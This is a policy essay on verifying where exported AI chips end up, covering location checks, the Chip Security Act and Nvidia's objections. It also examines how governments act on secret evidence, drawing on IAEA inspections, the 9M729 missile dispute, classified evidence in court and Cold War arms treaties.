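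The authors are much less enthusiastic about location verification than the simulation might suggest. They expect it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but they also find "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value. They think these shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. They want physical inspections to supplement the pings, because BIS can use a missing reply only to decide where to look.

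CSET recommends that BIS start by letting companies choose their own method, so that industry can test several before BIS decides whether to mandate one. It also recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company that ran the servers itself would have to report its own customers and ask foreign buyers to trust its account of what the servers record.

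### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill in the House a week later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the amended bill's main provisions, which are looser than the original's.

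| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies must be able to verify | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable |
| How they can do it | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | A similar range of mechanisms, with periodic on-site audits or inventories as one listed option |
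| Deadline for the Commerce Department to impose the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |

The newer aim suits ping-based checks well. A 10 ms round trip to Singapore can show that a chip is not in mainland China, even though it can't confirm that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur. However, the Commerce Department would not have to choose ping-based checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the alternatives as facility inspections and company attestations, which are companies' own statements about where their chips are. If the department accepted attestations alone, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

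Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects most strongly to the word "periodic". Companies that know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, so Rehman wants audits to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The alleged preparations for the Commerce Department's visit in the Super Micro case support this criticism. But Rehman accepts that "periodic" need not mean regular. The department could arguably meet the wording by requiring one audit a year on a date it keeps secret, but the wording would equally allow an audit every January with a month's notice.

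Rehman also criticises the longer deadline and suspects that industry pressure caused it. At the 2025 rate in Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers would move about 140,000 chips in the extra six months, and a location requirement would have stopped only some of them. The Commerce Department could act before the deadline.

The Senate bill would also create a large store of secret findings. It would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require licence holders to supply the information. Licence holders would also have to report promptly any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. Foreign intelligence services would value this record because it would show where America's allies keep their most powerful computers.

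The bill does little to protect that data. Its confidentiality clause would require the department to "prioritize confidentiality" when it introduced a second set of security mechanisms, but the clause does not cover the original location checks. The bill also does not define confidentiality or list who could see the register.

Before requiring any second set of mechanisms, the department would have a year to study them with the Defense Department and report to Congress. The report would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The study would cover each mechanism's reliability, its effect on chip performance and any new vulnerabilities it might create. It would also have to estimate the cost to smugglers of defeating each mechanism at scale.

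That last estimate would be a good candidate for the annex if the cost is low, but if the cost is high, publishing the estimate could deter smugglers without showing them how to get around the mechanism. An unclassified report is not necessarily public, though. The Senate bill would require the department to send the report to two congressional committees, but not require anyone to publish the technical specifications.

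The Chip Security Act is not yet law. Its supporters are trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it along with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the supporters needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Negotiators could still change the wording, and both chambers would have to vote on the final bill.

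### Objections from the chip industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" was too strong, since *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. But a demonstration with cooperative engineers does not show that the method would work on millions of chips whose owners might want to cheat. CSET partly concedes the association's point by recommending a testing period.

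Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, the company said "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster is not a neutral source, since he wants the bill to pass.

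Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence as a tool for customers to monitor their chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later, Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed it to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses communication delays, among other data, to assess whether chips are where they should be.

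It is therefore hard to argue that timing-based checks are impossible, but it is less clear whether they work against determined cheats. Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 chips, roughly 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count. Its use was voluntary until November 2026, so the customers who used it had little reason to fake their location.

Nvidia's other objection concerns back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that building back doors or "kill switches" into chips would give hackers and hostile states something to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government kept copies of the keys and classified the chip's cipher. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the part of the system that gave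 the government access.

The Clipper chip is a good argument for Kerckhoffs's principle, since outside cryptographers might have found that flaw before the government built the chips. It is a weaker argument against ping-based checks, because the server needs only public keys, which a thief could not use to read a customer's data or control a chip. A thief who broke into the server might still steal the location records, and the software that replies to the server could contain bugs.

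The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location verification, replies that modern AI chips can already prove their configuration to a remote party. Nvidia sells this feature to customers who want to protect confidential data. Developers could add a location check through a software update, which the group says would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities". This answers part of the objection, but the update could still introduce software vulnerabilities. Publishing the code would let customers look for them.

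Reber also distinguished back doors from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when customers could decline it, but it fits less well now that Nvidia has made it compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States.

### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any.

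The summons came about two weeks before Reuters revealed the trackers hidden in shipments, so that report can't have caused it. The American proposals the regulator cited were public, and the White House was openly interested in building location tracking into chips. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* describes comments that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made to Bloomberg about it.

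A publicly specified location check might have given Nvidia a better answer in 2025, when it could only deny that its chips had a secret function and buyers had no practical way to verify this. If the United States had published the check's specification and code, Chinese engineers could have confirmed that it measured a round-trip time and did not copy data. They would still have needed evidence that the chip had no undisclosed functions, because a specification only describes what a chip should do, and examining billions of transistors for an extra function is extremely difficult.

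The Senate bill's study of further mechanisms would have included "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or disabling them. A buyer who trusted the location check might still reasonably fear that a later software update would add a remote shutdown. Congress could reduce this fear by ruling out shutdown functions, or by requiring a published specification before any new function reached customers.

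Beijing would probably have objected anyway. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 China criticised the plan to put the three chip measures into the defence bill. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it has a reason to cast doubt on American ones however they work.

Nvidia now requires overseas cloud companies to install a location tool whose code they can read. Their response may show how buyers react to a published check. If many refuse or switch suppliers, publishing the code will not have been enough to reassure them. Compliance would be harder to interpret, since companies that need Nvidia's chips may install the tool without trusting it.

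## Acting on secret evidence without exposing its source

If thousands of chips stop responding to location checks, BIS knows something may be wrong, but it may need an informant or an intercepted message to find out where the chips went. It then has to persuade others to act, such as a jury or the government of the country where the chips are. They will ask how BIS knows, and smugglers could learn from the answer which phone to stop using or which colleague talked.

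### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state has to weigh revealing evidence of a violation against protecting the source or method that produced it. The dilemma arises only if the state would gain from proving the violation and would also suffer when others changed their behaviour in response. A state that catches an ally cheating often doesn't want to prove it and stays quiet. If the violator already knows that a satellite is watching, or can't afford to move its factory underground, the state loses little by publishing a satellite photograph.

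The dilemma weakens deterrence even when detection is good. In the earlier example, 100 potential violators each gain 1 from a violation and face a penalty of 5 if punished. Suppose a secret method identifies 40 of them, but the agency can bring only 10 cases without exposing the method. Violators who know this face an expected penalty of 0.5, which is less than their gain, so they carry on. If the agency could safely use the evidence in 30 cases, the expected penalty would be 1.5 and all 100 would comply.

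Governments have hurt their own monitoring in the past by disclosing what it found. When the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, it won support at home and put pressure on Moscow. But a CIA memo from March 1963, which Carnegie and Carson quote, said American intelligence had been "goaded into revealing so much about its workings" that the Soviets would know which mistakes to avoid. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs showing evidence of mass graves. Serbian leaders saw from them what outsiders could detect, and had the graves dug up and the remains scattered.

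Carnegie and Carson think that publishing a conclusion without revealing how the state reached it usually fails, for two reasons. The missing details are often what a court or a peacekeeping mission needs to check the claim and look for more evidence. Accusers also tend to have a stake in the outcome, so an audience that can't examine the evidence has good reason to suspect manipulation. A state could show everything to a few close allies, but they are rarely the governments it needs to convince. In the nuclear case, for example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

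### An international body that can keep secrets

Carnegie and Carson propose a third option, in which the state gives its evidence to an international organisation that can protect it. The organisation's experts compare the evidence with what they know from other sources. They publish their conclusion and any new evidence they have gathered themselves, but keep the state's evidence secret. This works only if the state trusts the organisation with secrets and everyone else trusts its judgement. Carnegie and Carson's theory implies that states will share less with an organisation that passes on everything it receives, whereas many scholars had argued that international organisations help states cooperate by spreading information.

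Almost half of the 106 international organisations in Carnegie and Carson's data have some process for handling confidential information. One of their main examples is the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The United States helped set up the tribunal but at first withheld intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted stronger protections, including more closed witness hearings, American officials handed over material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

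Leaks are the obvious danger, but the authors conclude from their interviews that they are rarer than outsiders expect, partly because states brief a few named officials instead of a whole bureaucracy. One official admitted that members of his organisation expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. Members still shared information because the systems kept everyone else out. That protection is of little use if the state under investigation is one of the few that can break in, as China or the United States presumably would be in a dispute about AI chips.

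### The evidence from nuclear inspections

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tests the theory on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that countries are not making weapons. Until the early 1990s, the agency mainly verified what governments chose to declare. It missed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, which came to light in 1991. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* puts much of the blame for this failure on Washington's unwillingness to share its intelligence.

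The agency then began accepting intelligence from member states about other members and became better at protecting it. It now compares each government's declaration with a file that may contain inspection results, trade data, satellite images and intelligence from other states, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012).

Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of a country seeking nuclear weapons during the study period. They found that once the agency could protect intelligence better, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Both results fit the theory. States that expect inspectors to receive good intelligence should be less willing to build a secret plant and more likely to close one that inspectors ask about.

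However, the Carnegie and Carson book covers only 14 countries. Eight of the cases, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, end by 1991, so they provide little evidence of how those countries would have behaved under the new system. The cases of Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria continue past 1991, but only Syria's begins after that year. Israel and Pakistan are poor tests because they were American partners, which Washington would protect under the theory, so the later evidence comes largely from the other four countries.

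Any of several other changes in the same period could have reduced the number of suspected facilities. The Cold War ended, satellites improved, and shock at Iraq's secret nuclear program gave governments a stronger reason to share intelligence, whether or not the IAEA had become better at protecting it. From 1997 the agency offered states an agreement called the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The count also omits any facility hidden so well that nobody suspected it. Records of intelligence sharing are incomplete too, because governments and the agency try to keep it secret.

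The Syrian case shows that states may not use a secure channel in time, even when one exists. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. The United States told the IAEA only in April 2008 that the building had been a nuclear reactor, and by then Syria had buried the remains. The United States and Israel had chosen to deal with the reactor without inspectors, regardless of whether the IAEA could keep a secret.

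### The power to choose what inspectors see

Carnegie and Carson worry that this solution gives states with intelligence subtle influence. These states can report their rivals and say nothing about their friends, because nobody else knows what they have withheld. According to Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book, the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country does, and the agency has looked harder at Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan. Enforcement could be unfair overall even if every finding were accurate.

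The bias can predate the sharing system. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme, but withheld them even though its officials recognised that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, offer a less selfish reason for such silence. Publicising a violation can weaken a rule by showing other states how often the rule is broken and how threatening the violator has become. A government might therefore deal with a violator privately to stop others from cheating too. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government is silent for this reason or to protect a friend.

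Secret evidence also makes an agency harder to check. In *Intel Inside*, Hibbs (2012) complained that specialists had changed how the IAEA's inspection system works without explaining the change even to the agency's own members. Jenkins reports in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* that two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, later assessed the agency's handling of Iran and called its lack of a transparent process a structural weakness. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing how it tests intelligence, how often it rejects it and which kinds of source it requires before acting. Publishing this would not identify an informant, but it also would not fix problems with the evidence supplied, since even a fair procedure can only assess what states hand over.

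### North Korea in 1993

North Korea let IAEA inspectors into its nuclear complex at Yongbyon in 1992. It had declared a small amount of plutonium, but the inspectors' samples of the plutonium did not match their samples of the waste from making it. In a statement to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA, Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the samples to gloves from different pairs and said the missing gloves should exist somewhere.

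American satellite images suggested where inspectors should look. The inspectors had briefly visited one building in September 1992, and their hosts had told them it had a single storey. Images from different stages of its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. On 9 February 1993 Blix asked for access to this building and another suspected waste site. According to IPPNW (2023), a federation of physicians opposed to nuclear weapons, North Korea refused, saying both were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

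Blix showed the images to the agency's board of governors in a closed session later that month. The board included governments that distrusted American intelligence, and they could now see the evidence without the United States publishing it. On 25 February the board called on North Korea to cooperate fully and grant access. On 1 April it voted 28 to 2, with China and Libya against, to find North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and refer the matter to the Security Council.

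The images probably persuaded the board because its own inspectors had already found mismatched samples. Without those samples, an accusation based on a hidden basement would have been much weaker. The Arms Control Association argues that inspections did more than American satellite imagery to reduce uncertainty about North Korea's nuclear past.

But the board could not make North Korea open the building. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had accepted inspections. It suspended its withdrawal in June, and according to the IAEA, by March 1994 it had agreed in principle to inspections of its seven declared sites, which did not include the two suspected sites. A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years, but the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic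 People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that the agency had been unable to carry out its full inspection agreement since 1993. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The disclosure probably did the United States little harm. American satellites had photographed the area since 1960, as Brookings (2016) notes, and North Korea must have known it. It was more useful for North Korea to learn that an analyst could go back to old images and find a basement that was no longer visible. Blix revealed this himself when he described the hidden storey to the Security Council in April. A government that wanted to avoid the same mistake could put a roof over the site before digging.

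### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States later suspected Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence. It raised its suspicion privately with Russia in 2013 and released the evidence in stages over the next five years.

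| Date | What the United States disclosed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | It told its NATO allies that it suspected a violation | Russia had said that it considered the matter closed |
| July 2014 | A State Department report publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, without naming the missile | Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations of its own |
| April 2017 | Another report listed the kinds of evidence it had given Russia, including the names of companies and the coordinates of tests | Russia continued to deny that any such missile existed |
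| November 2017 | A White House official named the missile as the 9M729 | Russia admitted that it had a missile of that name but said that its range was legal. NATO called for answers |
| November 2018 | The director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had tested it | NATO foreign ministers declared Russia in violation four days later |

Coats said Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, but to less than 500 km. Neither test would have proved a violation by itself. Together, according to Coats, the tests let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

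Outsiders could understand the accusation from this explanation, but they couldn't check it without the test data, and releasing that data could have revealed how well American sensors tracked missiles inside Russia. In January 2019 Russia invited foreign officers and journalists to see what it said was the missile's launch container. It gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. Seeing the container couldn't have settled the question anyway, because the range depends on the fuel and engine inside the missile.

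Allied governments were slow to endorse the accusation. In July 2018, four years after it was made public, NATO said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment", given that Russia had not provided a credible answer. The firmer statement in December came after both Coats's explanation and President Trump's October announcement that the United States would leave the treaty, so allies may also have wanted to show unity and blame Russia. The Dutch government had also told its parliament in November that its own intelligence confirmed the missile's existence, and an ally that can check an accusation with its own sources needs less disclosure from Washington.

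Secrecy about sensors is easier to defend than the United States' decision to withhold the missile's name until late 2017. It is unclear what that decision protected, since by its own account the United States had already given Russia details that identified the programme. Withholding the name mainly kept it from voters, journalists and independent analysts, and as long as they didn't know it, Russia could claim not to know which missile the Americans meant.

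Earlier publicity might not have changed Russia's plans. Coats said that Russia had completed the flight tests by 2015, and it began deploying the missile within about two years. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and Russia kept the missile. Stronger evidence came in October 2025, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country, and a Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

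### Classified evidence in court

Criminal courts allow less secrecy than diplomats do, because defendants have a right to challenge the case against them. In the 1970s, some American defendants with access to secrets threatened to reveal them at trial unless prosecutors dropped the charges, a tactic called graymail. Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), which lets a judge decide before trial which classified information can be used.

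Under CIPA, prosecutors can privately ask the judge for permission to delete or summarise classified details in the material they give the defence. Defendants must say in advance which classified information they expect to reveal, and the judge decides at a closed hearing whether it is relevant. The government can then offer a substitute, such as a summary or an admission of the facts that the secret would tend to prove. The judge can accept the substitute only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability" to make a defence. If the judge rejects it, the attorney general can still block disclosure, but the judge will then normally dismiss the charges or impose a smaller sanction, such as striking a witness's testimony.

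CIPA therefore protects secrets without letting prosecutors convict someone on evidence that the defence can't test. In 1989 a judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief charged in the Iran-Contra affair, because the attorney general would not release classified information that Fernandez needed for his defence.

Prosecutors faced a similar choice in United States v. Michaud. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a website for sharing child sexual abuse images, and ran it for about two weeks. Its users hid their internet addresses with the Tor browser, but the FBI used a flaw in the browser to uncover them. One address led agents to Jay Michaud in Washington State.

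Michaud's lawyers asked for the complete code, including the part that exploited the flaw, so that an expert could check whether it had done only what the warrant allowed. The FBI refused. Mozilla, whose Firefox browser shares much of its code with Tor's, had asked the court to make the government disclose the flaw to the company so that it could make repairs. Those repairs would have made the technique useless against updated browsers. After hearing the government's reasons in private, the judge decided that the FBI could keep the code secret but that prosecutors could not then use the evidence it had produced.

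In March 2017 prosecutors told the court that disclosure was "not currently an option" and asked for a dismissal that would let them bring charges again if this changed. Losing one case may have been acceptable to them, since the FBI counted at least 350 arrests in the United States from the wider investigation and most other judges had refused to order disclosure of the code. If every judge had ruled as Michaud's did, the FBI would have identified hundreds of suspects but prosecutors would have convicted very few of them.

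A chip-smuggling case could run into the same problem. Suppose a hidden tracker shows that servers said to be in Malaysia were in Shenzhen. Prosecutors could offer the location record and keep the tracker's design secret. But if the defence argued that the tracker was wrong, the judge might let a defence expert examine one of the devices. Investigators can reduce this risk by using a commercial tracker whose workings are not secret, and saving their best devices for finding leads.

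BIS can also act without a criminal trial, for instance by refusing a licence because of classified information about the buyer. This protects the source much better and takes less time. But the buyer may never learn the allegation, so an honest company has little chance of correcting a mistake. Refusing a licence is also a much milder threat to a smuggler than prison.

### Ways to use a finding and protect the method

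**Closed briefings** suit cases where a small group makes the decision, as the IAEA board did in 1993. They are quick and let participants ask questions, but everyone else has to take the result on trust. A government that changes its policy after a briefing can't fully explain the change to its voters. The risk of a leak also grows with each person briefed. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence sharing critical to effective verification but risky for both the agency supplying the intelligence and the organisation receiving it.

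**An agency can use a secret lead to find evidence it can disclose.** *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how IAEA inspectors investigate suspect sites themselves after tips from intelligence agencies. BIS could similarly respond to an intercepted message by inspecting a warehouse, then use the inspectors' photographs in court without mentioning the message. This produces the most convincing evidence of all the options, but it takes time and fails if inspectors are refused access, as happened in North Korea.

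An inspection can also give away the source. If BIS visits only companies that it has intelligence about, a company that gets a visit can infer that BIS has a source. Random inspections would make that harder to infer. If BIS chose 30 sites by lottery and added 5 because of tips, there would be only a one in seven chance that a given inspection came from a tip. The Allies used a similar trick in the Second World War when they learned from codebreaking where enemy supply ships were. Before attacking, they flew a reconnaissance aircraft where the crews could see it, so that the crews would think it had found them.

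Hiding the original lead in a criminal case also makes it harder for the defendant to challenge the evidence. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had passed on tips from intercepts and informants, and had told agents to invent a different starting point for their investigations. Defendants who did not know about the original source could not argue that it was unlawful or ask for evidence from it that helped their case. Prosecutors can avoid much of this problem by telling the judge about the source in private.

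**Releasing the finding alone** is the easiest option and often the least persuasive. The American official who accused DeepSeek of using banned chips gave no evidence, so whether people believed the claim depended mostly on whether they trusted the US government. An accuser can build credibility by making claims that others can test later. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States repeatedly published warnings based on intelligence that it would not show. Some allies doubted them until the invasion began. The warnings did not deter Russia, but their accuracy gave governments a reason to take later ones more seriously. A false accusation makes later ones harder to believe, as the United States found after its claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

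**Commercial satellite imagery** lets a government make its case with pictures that anyone can buy. Zegart (2023) gives an example in *Understanding Nuclear Threats*. After a fire in July 2020, Iran's atomic energy organisation published a photograph and described an "incident" at an "industrial shed" under construction. Within six days, a private research institute had published overhead images that contradicted this account, without anyone having to reveal a spy satellite. The building was a workshop for assembling centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the damage was severe.

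Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that commercial satellites now provide detailed images every day, but that deliberate concealment still makes nuclear sites hard to detect automatically. A satellite image could confirm that a site in Inner Mongolia is a large data centre with enough cooling for tens of thousands of chips, but not whether the chips are Nvidia's or Huawei's. For that, an accuser would still need a document, a witness or a signal from the chips themselves. And if officials tell journalists exactly where to point the satellite, the site's owner learns that a government was already interested in it.

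## What arms treaties opened and what they kept secret

Rival states that sign an arms treaty need proof of compliance as well as proof of cheating. A state that complies gives up weapons it could have built, and it gains little if the other side punishes it for cheating anyway. It also takes a risk by letting a rival inspect its weapons, because an inspector who counts missiles may also learn how to destroy them.

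False accusations weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of obeying. Suppose a state gains *x* by breaking the rule and then faces a penalty *T* with probability *p*. If it obeys, false alarms still bring the penalty with probability *q*. Obeying is the better choice only if *x* < (*p* − *q*)*T*. With a gain of 1, a penalty of 5 and a 40% chance of detection, the state complies if there are no false alarms, because the expected penalty of 2 exceeds the gain. If false alarms would bring the penalty 25% of the time, obeying reduces the expected penalty by only 0.75, so the state cheats. Secrecy may raise *p* by making evasion harder, but it can also raise *q*, because an accused state can't correct mistakes in evidence it never sees.

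### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a transparency-security trade-off keeps states paying for arms races that agreements could stop: monitoring open enough to prove compliance may also expose a state's weaknesses. They argue that states therefore refuse to let inspectors in, even though inspections could end the fear of secret cheating that is usually used to explain these arms races.

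They model a state that might secretly build a weapon and a rival that watches it. The two can make a deal without inspectors if the rival's own satellites and spies are good enough. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that the secret work succeeds before the rival can react, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is the most the rival can offer as a reward for complying. *G* is how much more the cheater gains from having the weapon than from being caught, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

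In an invented example, λ is 20%, *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. The temptation is then 5, and the rival must detect at least 37.5% of unfinished work to outweigh it, so satellites that detect half would be enough. If the weapon were worth 45 to the cheat instead of 30, the temptation would be 8 and the rival would have to detect at least 75%, so it would need inspectors as well.

Inspections must also not reveal too much. With enough access, inspectors learn so much about the other state's defences that their own government would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal. If access wide enough to detect 60% of cheating already reveals that much, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides, because the rival needs to detect at least 75%. If the two sides could design inspections that detect 80% before revealing that much, any level between 75% and 80% would work.

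The trade-off is worse when the banned item is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods or kept near other secrets. Warships should therefore be easier to limit than cyber weapons. Data centres, which draft AI treaties would limit, are as hard to hide as warships but can look much the same in civilian and military use.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report it, and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Air forces were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that intrusive inspection could verify compliance with such limits, but Britain would not accept it at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors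 might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

This is good evidence because British officials were writing to one another in private and had little reason to invent an excuse. Public objections to inspection are less reliable, since a government that doesn't want a treaty can use inspections as a pretext. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

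Coe and Vaynman's other cases are Iraq after 1991 and the Cold War. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964 but agreed on similar limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough to replace inspectors.

### Satellites that the treaties did not describe

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, and by 1968 analysts were confident that they would have seen any new complex of long-range missiles. But neither government publicly discussed its spy satellites.

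The negotiators solved this problem with the phrase "national technical means of verification". In both agreements, each side promised to use its own means in line with international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The last promise did not require changes to existing construction practices, according to the text of the Interim Agreement published by Aerospace Corporation (2021).

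The phrase protected satellites without requiring either side to name them. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* reports that the United States had just launched its first RHYOLITE satellite, which intercepted signals from Soviet missile tests, and its first HEXAGON, which photographed large areas in detail. The treaties protected both new satellites without revealing that they existed.

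The vagueness also had drawbacks. Major Harold Coyle followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites. He worried that the Soviets might later challenge the satellites, or American listening stations abroad, because the two sides had no agreed statement that current practices were legal. The treaties did not settle whether developing an anti-satellite weapon counted as interference.

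In 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, had proposed a more open system, with publicly announced satellites built only to check the treaty. The spy satellites could then stay secret, and if one of them found a violation, the open satellites could provide a public basis for the accusation. The government rejected the idea.

On one issue, the United States told the Soviets which tests it would treat as violations, but not how it would detect them or which ones it was likely to miss. American officials feared that the Soviets would disguise a missile-defence interceptor as an ordinary anti-aircraft missile, so they listed three kinds of test that they would regard as evidence of this, including firing an anti-aircraft missile at an incoming warhead. Lew Allen, an NRO general, wrote in August 1972 that photographs would probably not expose the disguise, and that the list obliged the United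 States to have intelligence that could. The government still censors the parts of his memo that describe the satellite capabilities needed.

The United States and the Soviet Union took their questions about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. The minutes of one Geneva meeting, the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), remained secret until 2003. This privacy let one side ask about a strange building without making a public accusation, and let the other explain it or stop the work without admitting guilt.

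This arrangement relied on both governments wanting to settle disputes quietly. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration gave the commission a much smaller role between 1981 and 1985, while growing public allegations of Soviet cheating made its discussions less useful. The public could not tell whether the commission had resolved a complaint or buried it.

### Why Carter acknowledged the satellites

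President Kennedy made the satellite programme secret partly because he feared that the Soviets would attack the satellites if the United States admitted to spying from space. By 1972 the Soviets had their own reconnaissance satellites, so this was less of a worry. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, recounts that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed acknowledging the American satellites that June. Laird noted that they were already widely known and argued that an official statement would make the government's promises about verification more credible. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, decided against it.

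The National Reconnaissance Office also opposed any public statement. It accepted that the people responsible for ratifying the SALT agreements should receive full information, but only in private. As a result, when reporters or members of Congress asked in public how the United States would catch Soviet cheating, officials had to break the secrecy rules or seem evasive. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, described this problem in 1974.

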